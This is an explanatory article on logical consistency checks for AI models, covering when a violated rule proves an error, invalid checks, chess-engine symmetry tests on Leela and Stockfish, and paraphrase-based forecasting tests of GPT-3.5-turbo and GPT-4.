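# Logical consistency checks for AI models and the problem of invalid checks

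## What a consistency check is and when a violation proves an error

A consistency check asks an AI model several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Most tests of AI models compare each answer with the ground truth, a correct answer known beforehand, but for some tasks nobody knows the correct answer. The events in a forecasting question have not happened yet, a chess engine plays better than any person who might grade its moves, and lawyers disagree about how a court should have decided a case. A consistency check can still expose errors in these tasks, provided that the questions are related in the way the tester assumes.

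Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate the idea with the 2026 football World Cup. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, the opening round. A team must survive the group stage to win the cup, so its chance of surviving must be at least as large as its chance of winning, however good the team is. At least one of the forecasts is therefore wrong, possibly both, and nobody can tell which from the two numbers alone.

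The tournament's result does not settle it either. Argentina got through the group stage and lost the final 1–0 to Spain on July 19, 2026 (PBS News, *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0*, 2026). That outcome is compatible with both a 50% and a 5% forecast that Argentina would win the title.

Scoring shows one clear sense in which this pair of probabilities is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. Forecasts of 50% for the title and 40% for surviving the group stage score 0.205 if Argentina goes out in the group stage and 0.305 if it gets further, with or without the title. Forecasts of 45% for both would score 0.2025 for an early exit, 0.2525 for survival without the title and 0.3025 for the title. Because the contradictory pair scores worse in all three cases, a forecaster could have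 recognized the mistake before the first match.

### The general form

Fluri and colleagues state a consistency rule as an implication:

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds.

Here x₁ to xₙ are inputs, such as the two World Cup questions, and y₁ to yₙ are their correct answers, which may be unknown. P is a relation among the inputs, and Q is a relation among the answers. People must be able to verify both relations, even when they cannot verify any single answer. A model f is consistent with the rule if its answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) satisfy Q whenever the inputs satisfy P.

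Each check runs on a tuple, which is a group of related inputs. If the model answered every input in the tuple correctly, its answers would be y₁ to yₙ, and since P holds of the inputs, Q would hold of the answers. A violation means that Q fails, so the model must have gotten at least one input wrong. This proof doesn't use the value of any y, so it works without ground truth. It also doesn't show how many of the n answers are wrong, so a violation among four questions narrows the search for the error less than a violation between two.

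Many rules fit this form. The table gives four, with examples that follow Fluri and colleagues. The answers are probabilities in the first three rows and a quantity in the last.

| Check | P: how the inputs relate | Q: what correct answers satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase invariance | x₂ asks the same thing as x₁ in other words | y₁ = y₂ | Two wordings of a question on the Cavendish banana's share of exports in 2035 |
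| Negation | x₂ asks whether the event in x₁ will fail to happen | y₁ + y₂ = 1 | Will women hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035? Will they hold half or fewer? |
| Entailment | The event in x₁ cannot happen unless the event in x₂ does | y₁ ≤ y₂ | Argentina wins the World Cup; Argentina survives the group stage |
| Monotonic change over time | x₂ asks for the same running total at a later date | y₁ ≤ y₂ | How many people will have climbed Everest by 2028? By 2032? |

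Testers usually tolerate small violations. A model that gives 61% to one wording and 60% to another has strictly broken the first rule, but Fluri and colleagues measure the size of each violation and count only those above a threshold as strong. Many language models also pick their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on two runs. A contradiction caused by this randomness still proves an error, since two different probabilities for one event cannot both be correct, but it would have appeared without any rewording. Fluri and colleagues do not excuse such contradictions, because they think a model that often contradicts itself by chance alone should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions.

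### Hard constraints, soundness and completeness

A hard constraint is a relation that correct answers must always satisfy when their inputs are related in a specified way. The Argentina rule is a hard constraint because it follows from the format of the tournament. A rule of thumb, by contrast, might say that a party leading the polls by ten points in the last week should get more than a 50% chance of winning. This rule would catch forecasting errors that no rule of logic can catch, but a forecaster who had good reason to think the polls were badly off could break it and be right.

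A check is sound if every violation of it shows a real error by the model. It is unsound, or invalid, if a model that answered correctly could fail it. Completeness is the extent to which a set of checks finds the errors that exist. Fluri and colleagues mainly keep to hard constraints and accept that they will find fewer errors that way. They expect that as models improve and errors become rare, testers may need looser rules to find any. People or trustworthy models would then have to inspect the violations and discard those that rest on invalid checks. The need for this vetting also grows as real errors become scarce, because false alarms can make up a larger share of the violations.

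Software researchers sometimes use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test as sound if everything it accepts is correct, and as complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A check that never raises a false alarm, which Fluri and colleagues call sound, is complete under this definition.

An unsound check is also different from a false alarm. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023), a paper on generating such rules automatically, defines a false alarm as a pair of inputs on which the program gives two correct outputs and the rule still fails. An unsound check may happen to fail on a question that the model did get wrong. That violation is not a false alarm, because there is a real error, but it does not prove the error.

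### Why passing is weak evidence

Consistency is a claim about all inputs that satisfy P, so one counterexample refutes it. Fluri and colleagues note that consistency is hard to prove for most properties, and that the problem is NP-hard for one of them, invariance to small adversarial changes in the input. No one knows an efficient general method for solving NP-hard problems. In practice, a tester checks a finite number of tuples and reports how many failed.

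A model can pass the checks on every possible tuple and still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes paraphrase invariance because its answers never change, negation because 50% and 50% make 100%, and entailment because 50% is not less than 50%. But its answers carry no information about football or the Senate. A more realistic example is a model that badly overrates Argentina, giving it a 50% chance of winning the title and a 95% chance of getting through the group stage, when an informed forecaster would say 10% and 85%. Both answers are too high, but they pass entailment because the title is still rated less likely than getting through the group stage.

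Rules also differ in how much evidence of consistency a pass provides. A model that picked two probabilities at random, evenly between 0 and 1, would satisfy the entailment rule half the time, because either number is equally likely to be the smaller. It would almost never give two paraphrases the same number. Passing a single inequality check therefore rules out little. Fluri and colleagues conclude that passing simple checks would not be enough to justify absolute trust in a future model.

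### Where the idea comes from

Software testers had to check programs without knowing the correct answers long before anyone tested language models. They call any procedure that distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones an "oracle", and the lack of such a procedure the "oracle problem". Barr and colleagues quote an early description of programs with this problem as ones that people write to find out the answer and would not need if they already knew it.

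Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around the problem in *Metamorphic Testing*, which gave the method its name. They started from tests that a program had apparently passed and asked what else the results could reveal. In one example, they planted an error in a program that solves systems of linear equations. The program solved a system of three equations correctly, but when they swapped the second and third equations, it reported that there was no solution. The order of the equations does not affect their solution, so the two results together revealed an error. Checking the first solution by substituting it into the equations could have missed the error, because that solution was correct.

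The standard example today is the sine function, which does not appear in the 1998 report. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, ask whether −0.5365 is a correct output for sin(12). Few people could tell, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and π − 12 and compare the outputs. In the terms used above, P is x₂ = π − x₁ and Q is y₁ = y₂. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. A clear mismatch reveals a fault, but a faulty program can still pass, for example by returning zero for every input.

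Programmers had used identities of this sort to check numerical software before 1998. According to Segura and colleagues, metamorphic testing extended the idea to any relation between several runs of a program, including inequalities. In one of their examples, a search engine should not find more pages for two keywords together than for the first alone. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. They say it differs from earlier work because it targets tasks where the ground truth is beyond human knowledge, while earlier work mostly dealt with answers that were merely hard to obtain.

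Much of the appeal of consistency checks for language models is that they save work. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a tester can define a relation once and then apply it to millions of inputs without a single labeled answer. But a person or a program still has to produce those millions of related inputs, and each of them has to satisfy P.

### Three places where a check can fail

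A violation proves an error only if the rule is true without exception, the inputs actually stand in relation P, and the tester compares the answers correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the model's answers may all be correct.

A forecaster can break a rule without making an error if the rule is not a necessary truth. For example, a tester might assume that whoever wins the US presidency must have won the popular vote, and so require forecasters to give a candidate no higher chance of winning the presidency than of winning the popular vote. The electoral college makes that rule false, and a good forecaster will sometimes break it. One of Fluri and colleagues' rules, that the men's 100-meter world record cannot get slower over time, has a small gap of the same kind. Athletics authorities can annul a record after a failed drug test, and the official time then goes back up.

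Invalid rules are hardest to catch when they nearly always hold. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested a toy calculator with the rule that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than one increases their sum. The rule held in 99% of runs and failed when both numbers were zero. Ayerdi and colleagues give the example of a rule that lowering an exponent by one always changes the result, which fits a handful of observed runs but is false for the bases 0 and 1. Language models make similar mistakes when they write rules. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a model assumed that extra spaces and line breaks at the end of a file in YAML, a text format for data, never change how a program reads it. A program that reads YAML broke the rule, and the format's specification showed that the program was right.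 ChatGPT's attempts to repair the rule mostly worked only for the kinds of files given as examples in the prompt.

The second premise fails when the rule is true but the inputs do not fit it. For example, "Will astronauts land on Mars before 2035?" is not a paraphrase of "Will astronauts land on Mars by the end of 2035?" because it excludes 2035. A forecaster who sees a 4% chance of a first landing during that year should give answers four points apart. Similarly, if a question about whether regulators will approve a drug in the European Union is paraphrased as a question about Europe, it now includes countries with their own regulators, such as Switzerland. Negations can also be wrong. The opposite of "more than half the senators will be women" is "half or fewer"; "fewer than half" is wrong because a hundred senators can split evenly.

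A tester can sometimes use such a pair for a different check. The two Mars questions are invalid as a paraphrase check, but they make a valid entailment check because any landing before 2035 is also a landing by the end of 2035.

Even the sine rule can go wrong here. A computer stores π to a limited number of digits, so it cannot compute π − x exactly. For x = 0, a good sine program returns zero, but for the stored value of π it returns about 0.0000000000000001, which is the correct sine of that stored value. A tester who required the two results to be exactly equal would wrongly report a fault in the program.

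Whether a failure is of the first or second kind can depend on how the tester writes P. Chen and colleagues observe that the shortest route from a to b in a network is as long as the shortest route from b to a, but only if every link runs both ways. If P includes that condition, a network with one-way links is a bad input for a true rule; if P omits it, the rule itself is false. Segura and colleagues mention such preconditions, which restrict the inputs to which a relation applies.

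The third premise concerns how the answers are compared. Suppose a model answers one question with "0.5%" and its paraphrase with "0.005". These are the same number, but a program that drops the percent sign would treat the first as a hundred times the second. Free text is harder to compare. Terragni notes that two outputs can differ and both be acceptable, and that a score of their similarity then becomes part of the test, with errors of its own. The score can flag acceptable differences as violations, and it can also miss real contradictions. For example, a crude similarity measure would pass two answers that differ only in the word "not", because the rest of their words match.

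All three failures look the same to the tester, who sees only a violation. Duque-Torres and colleagues write that, in current practice, testers still had to tell real faults from ill-fitting rules entirely by hand. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) found many false alarms in their study of language tasks, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, most often because the input had been rewritten incorrectly.

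### Why sameness of meaning is hard to establish

Cho and colleagues note that anyone can turn a number x into −x exactly, but an instruction such as "replace the keywords with unrelated terms" doesn't specify which words are keywords or what counts as unrelated. Paraphrasing is imprecise in the same way, and in a paraphrase check P is only the claim that the two texts mean the same thing.

A check that requires equal answers to two statements is sound whatever the facts only if each statement entails the other, meaning that neither can be true while the other is false. "The regulator fined the bank in May for late reporting" entails "The regulator fined the bank", but the reverse does not hold, so a careful forecaster would give the shorter statement a higher probability. A filter that tested only whether the longer statement entails the shorter one would accept the pair. *Explanation-Guided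 Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, runs it in both directions, and keeps the lower score. This catches paraphrases that have lost a detail, but the score is still an estimate, and the paper describes the resulting test as approximate.

People face a similar difficulty when judging whether two statements mean the same thing. One imaginable circumstance in which one statement is true and the other false shows that they differ in meaning, but showing that they do not differ requires ruling out every such circumstance. A reader who compares two wordings and notices no difference has the same modest kind of evidence as a tester whose model has passed a check.

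Many questions can also be read in more than one way before anybody rewrites them. In an example of a valid paraphrase from Fluri and colleagues, the original question asks whether "the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports" will fall below 50% by 2035. The paraphrase asks whether the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports will drop under 50% before 2035. "By 2035" may or may not include the year 2035, while "before 2035" excludes it. A reader could also, less plausibly, take the original to mean exports of all goods, in which case the share is already below 50%. Most people will understand the two questions the same way, and it is fair to expect a model to do so too. Still, a model that included 2035 and therefore gave the original a slightly higher probability would not be wrong. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, but acknowledge that they may have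 missed some that could plausibly be read as describing different events.

How much such a slip matters depends on the subject and on how much inconsistency the tester tolerates. A year more or less hardly changes the forecast for an event that could happen at any time this century, and a threshold of a few points will allow for the difference. For a space mission with a launch date in 2035, the same two words can change the correct answer from near zero to near certainty. Whoever vets the paraphrases therefore needs to know the subject as well as the language.

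## Chess engines: checks that follow from the rules of the game

Chess avoids the main difficulty with paraphrases, because its rules determine whether two positions are equivalent. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can verify that a position and its mirror image give the players the same possibilities. Very few people can check a chess engine's evaluation of either position, since engines play far better than the best human players. Testers can measure an engine's strength by having it play games, but a win doesn't show which of its evaluations were right.

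Fluri and colleagues mainly tested Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine. Its neural network estimates how good a position is, and a search through possible continuations refines the estimate. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1 for the player whose turn it is, where 1 means a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

### The four checks and their conditions

A move is forced when it is the player's only legal move, for instance when the king is in check and the only way out is to move it to one square. Making a forced move cannot change who should win. The score is given from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, so the score after the move should be the negative of the score before it. A program can confirm that a move is forced by listing the legal moves.

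**Rotations and reflections.** A square board has eight orientations. The web page *Leapfrog* derives them from three reflections: top to bottom, left to right, and across a diagonal. Using or omitting each one gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. All eight are equivalent if the position has no pawns and neither side can still castle. Pawns only move forward, so turning the board around would make them move in the wrong direction. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, requires both pieces to be on their starting squares.

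**Swapping the two sides.** This check works for any position, including those with pawns. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists the steps: flip the board top to bottom, change the color of every piece, give the turn to the other player and swap the two sides' castling rights. If a pawn can be captured en passant, a capture available for one turn only, the tester must also flip the square where the capturing pawn would land. Leela's score should stay the same, because the player to move has the same prospects as before.

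**Recommended moves.** The tester plays the move Leela recommends and has Leela score the resulting position. If the move really is best, the score should again only change sign. Here the tester cannot verify that the move is best by looking at the board, because the condition depends on Leela's choice of move.

### Results for Leela

Fluri and colleagues tested forced moves, recommended moves and swapped sides on 400,000 middle-game positions from a database of master-level games. They tested rotations and reflections on positions without pawns. These are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones in which both sides had the same four pieces. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each and recorded the largest difference in score. Leela searched 400 nodes per position, where a node is roughly one position that the search examines. The table shows how often the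 scores differed by more than each threshold, after allowing for the expected change of sign.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
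| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.05 means the chance of winning changes by 2.5 percentage points, and a difference of 0.5 means it changes by 25 points. Rotating or reflecting the board therefore changed Leela's estimate slightly in about 40,000 positions and drastically in about 180.

The rows do not rank the checks fairly. Taking the largest difference over several orientations gives each artificial position more chances to fail, and such positions are unlike the games Leela learned from. Swapping the sides is an easy test for Leela because its network receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its swapped twin produce almost the same input. An engine could get a similar advantage on rotations by first turning every pawnless board to a standard orientation.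 It would then pass the check even if it misjudged all eight orientations equally. Release notes in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960* describe a format for Leela's training data meant to remove such duplicates.

### One failure in full

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance.

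Leela computes the chance of winning as ½(q + 1 − d), where q is the score and d is the chance of a draw. Black's 68% chance of winning means q = 0.36 + d. Since d can be at most 0.32, Black's score was between 0.36 and 0.68. After Re8 it was White's turn, so a consistent engine would have given White a score between −0.68 and −0.36. But Re8 is a blunder that gives White an opportunity to checkmate. If Leela also gave a draw a very low probability by then, White's score was close to 1, which is at least about 1.36 too high to be consistent with the first evaluation.

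Leela's score for a position is the score of its best move, so the 68% was also its estimate of Black's chances after Re8. The two numbers are estimates of the same thing, so they cannot both be right. White's mating opportunity suggests that the 68% was wrong. Black's position may still have been good before the blunder, if another move kept the advantage. A failed recommended-move check can therefore reveal a bad move as well as a bad evaluation.

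### More search, and a search for failures

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. With a single node, which means no search, 53.9% of score pairs differed by more than 0.05. The share fell to 19.5% at 400 nodes and 6.5% at 3,200 nodes. This eightfold increase from 400 nodes cut these failures by a factor of three and larger ones by a factor of up to 6.6. The relation between search and failures was close to a straight line with both on logarithmic scales. At the lowest threshold, halving the failures therefore takes almost four times as much search.

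Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare failures, so the researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and favored those on which Leela's score changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then exchanged pieces between pairs of boards, made small random changes such as moving one piece, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting over. After 50,000 boards, 0.09% had score differences above 0.75, compared with 0.01% in random sampling. Two more runs reached 0.2% and 0.08%. But the algorithm found fewer boards with differences above 0.05 (8.9%, compared with 15.0% in random sampling).

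None of the boards had pawns or castling rights, so the rotation was valid however extreme the result. With a looser check, such a search could have selected invalid inputs instead. The percentages measure how well the algorithm finds failures, not how often Leela misjudges positions in real games.

Stockfish, another engine far stronger than any person, also failed all four checks. Fluri and colleagues tested a version with a neural network and one with an older, hand-written evaluation function, and gave each enough search to play about as well as Leela. Swapping the sides changed the network version's score by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of positions. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with Leela's 0.4%, because Stockfish more readily scores a position as a certain win or loss, which inflates the differences.

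The hand-written version was more consistent than the network version. Rotations and reflections changed its score by more than 0.5 in 0.4% of positions, compared with 1.8% for the network version. But it needed far more search to play equally well, and when Fluri and colleagues limited it to the network version's 81,000 nodes, the share of positions rose to 6.9%. They see this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation function.

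### Is an inconsistent score a fault in the engine?

Méndez and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, had independently applied similar checks to Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found notable deviations for every rule. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced these results but disputed what they meant. The original tests had Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). All four strong players Martin and colleagues interviewed considered that too shallow for any use.

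Violations were much rarer with realistic positions and a search depth of 20. Some appeared at one depth but not at others. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. With the sides swapped, it should have put Black ahead by the same amount, but it gave 2.17 pawns. At depths 19 and 21, the two scores agreed within the tolerance. Martin and colleagues analyzed 200 realistic positions further, and each had no violations beyond a certain depth.

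The researchers traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. The engine skips continuations that earlier results have made irrelevant, so the order affects which ones it examines. Transforming the board changes that order. When the researchers made Stockfish use matching move orders on randomly generated positions and their swapped versions, 95.4% of the differences at depth 10 disappeared, but only 10% of those at depth 20. They call the behavior "a feature, not a bug" because the code works as intended and a fix would use more computing time without making Stockfish stronger.

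The violations still reflect real errors. At depth 20, at least one of Stockfish's two scores for the Carlsen position was wrong. Martin and colleagues object to the further inference that a wrong score is a fault programmers should repair. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single evaluation still has reason to care about the violation.

### How hard the constraints are

The recommended-move check is the weakest of the four. A score such as 0.4 expresses uncertainty, which has to disappear by the end of the game. If N half-moves remain, Fluri and colleagues expect unavoidable changes on the order of 1/N per half-move. With 20 half-moves left, that is about 0.05, the lowest threshold in the table. They do not count such small differences as failures, so the 19.5% is not an error rate.

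Forced moves limit this effect. When a position has only one legal move, nearly all of the engine's search from that position already goes into the position after the move.

Move history can also break an equivalence. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose 48 such moves have gone by and White needs ten more to force checkmate. Black will be able to claim a draw, but on a rotated board with the count reset to zero, White wins. The symmetry is exact only if the tester carries over the count and rotates any earlier positions too. Hu and colleagues point out that the standard one-line notation for chess positions includes the count but no earlier positions.

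Leela's network also takes the seven previous positions as input. According to the Leela Chess Zero documentation, the engine by default makes up any missing ones when it starts from anything other than the normal opening position. Fluri and colleagues don't list this among the settings they changed. If they entered each position without its earlier moves, both positions in a rotated or swapped pair lacked their history, so the pair remained equivalent.

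The checks on forced and recommended moves are less exact because the two evaluations use different move histories. A search from the first position includes the real move leading to the second, while a fresh evaluation of the second uses a made-up history. This hardly matters under the rules, since a player who can force a win can do it without returning to an earlier position. But it changes the network's input, which could account for some of the 6.3% of forced moves with differences above 0.05. In those cases, Leela's evaluation of at least one board as given was still wrong, though it might not be wrong in a game with the real history.

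Hu and colleagues relaxed the castling condition when they tested six language models from 2025. In 349 of their 500 left-right reflections and 223 of their 500 rotations, the original position had castling rights that the transformed one lost. They kept a pair only if Stockfish scored both positions about equally, so these checks relied on an engine's evaluation instead of a proof from the rules. Castling can't explain the size of the failures on rotated boards, where no model scored more than 10.6% of the pairs within three pawns of each other. The models also rejected many legal boards, and in 818 of these rejections they wrongly stated that one side had more than one king.

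Some rules seem as certain as a symmetry but are false. One of Méndez and colleagues' rules was that replacing a piece such as a rook with a queen can never make a player's position worse. A counterexample has White's king on c6, a white rook on c7 and Black's lone king on a8, with Black to move. Black must move the king to b8, and White can go on to win. With a queen on c7 instead, Black has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. An engine that evaluated both positions perfectly would therefore break the rule.

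### Why an exact symmetry still needs a threshold

If two positions have the same correct score and an engine's scores for them differ by Δ, at least one of those scores is off by Δ/2 or more. Any difference therefore proves an error, but a difference of 0.05 guarantees an error of only 0.025 or more, compared with at least 0.25 for a difference of 0.5. For exact symmetries, a threshold on the difference filters out trivial errors, including the tiny variations that graphics processors introduce from run to run. For recommended moves, the threshold must also allow for the built-in change of about 1/N.

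The right threshold depends on the unit in which an engine reports its scores. Stockfish uses centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A change from 200 to −200 turns a likely win into a likely loss, but after an equally large change from 200 to 600, the player is still likely to win. Fluri and colleagues therefore converted Stockfish's scores to Leela's scale before comparing them.

Méndez and colleagues kept centipawns but set two limits, and Martin and colleagues did the same. After any expected change of sign, two scores x and y violate a rule only if |x − y| and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) both exceed their limits, typically 25 centipawns and 0.25. The Carlsen position failed because its scores of 66 and 217 gave a difference of 151 centipawns and a ratio of 0.53. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100, which both mean a clear win, would pass because the ratio is only about 0.05. The players Martin and colleagues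 interviewed did not think any single limit would suit all positions. They said 30 centipawns can matter in a quiet opening, while even a loss of 500 can be acceptable in a chaotic position.

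## Forecasts and court cases: paraphrases written by a model and checked by hand

The rules of chess can guarantee that two positions are equivalent, but nothing guarantees that two wordings of a forecasting question or court case mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues had language models reword such texts, then read the results themselves and removed rewordings that changed the meaning. They ran these experiments in 2023, mostly on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the failure rates are of historical interest. But later forecasting tests built on the design, and its weak points are easy to see in the published examples.

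### Four checks on forecasts

The forecasting test had 380 questions with 1,220 variants. Each prompt included a worked example. For questions about probabilities, the example was whether China's emissions would peak before 2030, with arguments for and against and a final answer of 90%. For questions about quantities, it was an estimate of how many climbers will have reached the top of every mountain above 8,000 meters by 2030. The model had to reason about a new question in the same way and finish with a single number. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero. Because the models' answers still varied a little, the researchers asked each question three times and took the median. They also repeated the tests at a temperature of 0.5, with six answers per question.

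The negation check uses 175 questions from Autocast, a collection of questions from forecasting platforms, and pairs each with its opposite. The size of a violation is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|, where p is the model's probability. For the paraphrase check, GPT-4 wrote three rewordings of each of 104 Autocast questions. The size of a violation is the largest of the model's four probabilities minus the smallest.

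Another 50 questions asked for a quantity, such as the men's 100-meter record or the number of new medicines US regulators approve, in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Here the violation is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years. ρ is 1 if the forecasts are in the expected order and −1 if they are in reverse order.

The last check used Bayes' rule. The chance that events A and B both happen equals p(A) × p(B given A), and also p(B) × p(A given B). The violation is the square root of the difference between the two products. In one of the 51 sets of questions, A was a Republican victory in the 2024 presidential election and B was a Republican win in the popular vote.

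All four measures run from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. The table shows their results at temperature zero.

| Check | Tuples | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong | GPT-3.5-turbo: mean | GPT-4: strong | GPT-4: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 0.34 | 10.9% | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 0.21 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| Monotonic change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 0.23 | 16.0% | 0.11 |
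| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 0.28 | 58.8% | 0.25 |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues see this as a sign that more complex checks could keep revealing errors after models learn to pass simple ones.

The rows are hard to compare because a violation of 0.2 means something different in each. A strong negation or paraphrase violation needs a gap of more than 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the violation is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 gives a violation of 0.2. Suppose a model gives 50% to each election event and 80% to each event given the other, so that both products are 0.40. If it lowers one of the 80% answers to 70%, one product drops to 0.35 and the violation is √0.05, or about 0.22, so a ten-point change in one answer is enough for a strong violation. In a blog post on their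 work, Fluri and colleagues describe the choice of equivalent thresholds as a design decision that later benchmarks should settle in a principled way.

Rounding alone can produce a strong violation of Bayes' rule, and both models favored multiples of 5%. A forecaster might believe that p(A) is 77%, p(B given A) 87%, p(B) 83% and p(A given B) 80.7%. These numbers are consistent, because p(A) times p(B given A) and p(B) times p(A given B) are both about 0.67. Rounded to 75%, 85%, 85% and 80%, they give products of 0.6375 and 0.68, and a violation of 0.21. The check is still sound, because the rounded numbers cannot all be right, but each is within two points of what the forecaster believes. Fluri and colleagues thought the effect of rounding was far too small to explain GPT-4's violations in general.

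The measure for change over time has a different flaw. A forecaster who expects a sprint record of 9.58 seconds to stand through 2036 and then fall to 9.55 by 2040 is consistent. But because four of the five forecasts are equal, the rank correlation drops to 0.71 and the violation is 0.15. If all five forecasts are equal, the correlation is undefined. Cases like the first fall below the threshold of 0.2, but they can still raise the mean violation.

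GPT-3.5-turbo's high failure rate on negation came from simple mistakes. In its worst answers, the researchers found that it had overlooked the word "not", misread the question as asking about the opposite event, or reasoned correctly but then reported the probability of the original event. These are real errors, but they are little evidence of how well it forecasts. GPT-4 handled negation correctly.

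### The same question four times

Since the models' answers vary from run to run, some paraphrase failures could have occurred without any rewording. To measure this, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical wording and left everything else unchanged. About 6% of the questions produced strong violations, compared with about 30% when the wording varied, so randomness accounts for roughly a fifth of the failures.

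The control leaves two possible explanations for the remaining inconsistency. Either the model gave different answers to equivalent questions, or the questions were not equivalent. Comparing paraphrased questions with repeated ones cannot separate these effects, because repeating a question does not change its meaning. The test relies entirely on the manual filter to separate them.

The researchers report this control only for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 failed on 13 of the 104 questions. If its answers to repeated questions had varied as much as GPT-3.5-turbo's, randomness would have produced about six failures, nearly half of the total.

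Fluri and colleagues also discuss a bias in GPT-4's favor. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases itself, so it may have found them easier than wording from another source, and its true failure rate may be higher. They add that a failure counts regardless of who wrote the question. That is true of valid paraphrases, but any invalid ones that got past the filter raise the measured failure rate.

### The banana question, word by word

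The table compares the two versions of Fluri and colleagues' question about the Cavendish, the standard supermarket banana.

| First version | Second version | Could a careful reader see a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| the share of Cavendish bananas in | the Cavendish's contribution to | Hardly. Neither says whether to measure by weight or by value. |
| global exports | worldwide banana exports | Only a reader who took the first version to mean exports of all goods. |
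| fall below 50% | drop under 50% | No. |
| by 2035 | before 2035 | Yes, if "by 2035" includes the year 2035. |

Forecasters disagree about the last row. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had predicted that a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight "by 2018". Virgin Galactic did so on December 13, 2018, and Brooks counted the prediction as correct in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019). *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a 2025 question on the prediction market Manifold, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the versatility of a well-educated adult. When a trader asked whether a release in July 2027 would count as "by 2027", its creator answered that it would not, because "by" meant "before".

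The banana pair probably came from a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Will the Cavendish account for less than 50% of banana exports worldwide*. That question avoids the problem because its deadline is "before 2035". If so, the rewording introduced the word "by".

The Metaculus community forecast, which stood at 48% in December 2024, can be used to estimate how much the extra year changes the answer. If the yearly chance of the Cavendish falling below half of exports is constant from 2025 to 2034, a total of 48% implies a yearly chance of about 6.3%. The year 2035 matters only if the event has not happened by then, which has a probability of 52%, so including it adds 0.52 × 6.3%, or about 3 percentage points. A careful forecaster could thus answer 51% to the version that includes 2035 and 48% to the version that doesn't.

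The yearly chance may not be constant. The main threat to the Cavendish is Fusarium wilt, a fungal disease, and the trade publication Fruitnet quotes an expert named Kema as saying that a major impact on exports may take a decade. That could make 2035 riskier than 2025. But the extra year alone would cause a strong violation only if it added more than 20 points, which would require a 38% chance that the share falls below half in that year. Nothing about a slowly spreading disease suggests a chance that high. The pair is not an exact paraphrase, but a model that failed on it by more than 20 points would almost certainly have made a real error.

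The same two words matter more on other subjects. Traders on the Manifold question gave AGI a 12% chance by 2027, 19% by 2028, 30% by 2029 and 44% by 2030, so moving the deadline by one year changed the forecast by 7 to 14 percentage points. If a model rightly gave answers 14 points apart to two versions of such a question, a small real inconsistency of another 7 points would bring the gap above the threshold, and the tester would count a strong violation.

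A different error, replacing "exports" with "production", would have ruined the banana question, because the Cavendish's share of production is already below 50%. It accounts for just under half of all bananas grown in the world, according to *Commodity in focus*, a page by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Both words sound natural in a question about bananas, so a reader who did not know the figures might miss the change.

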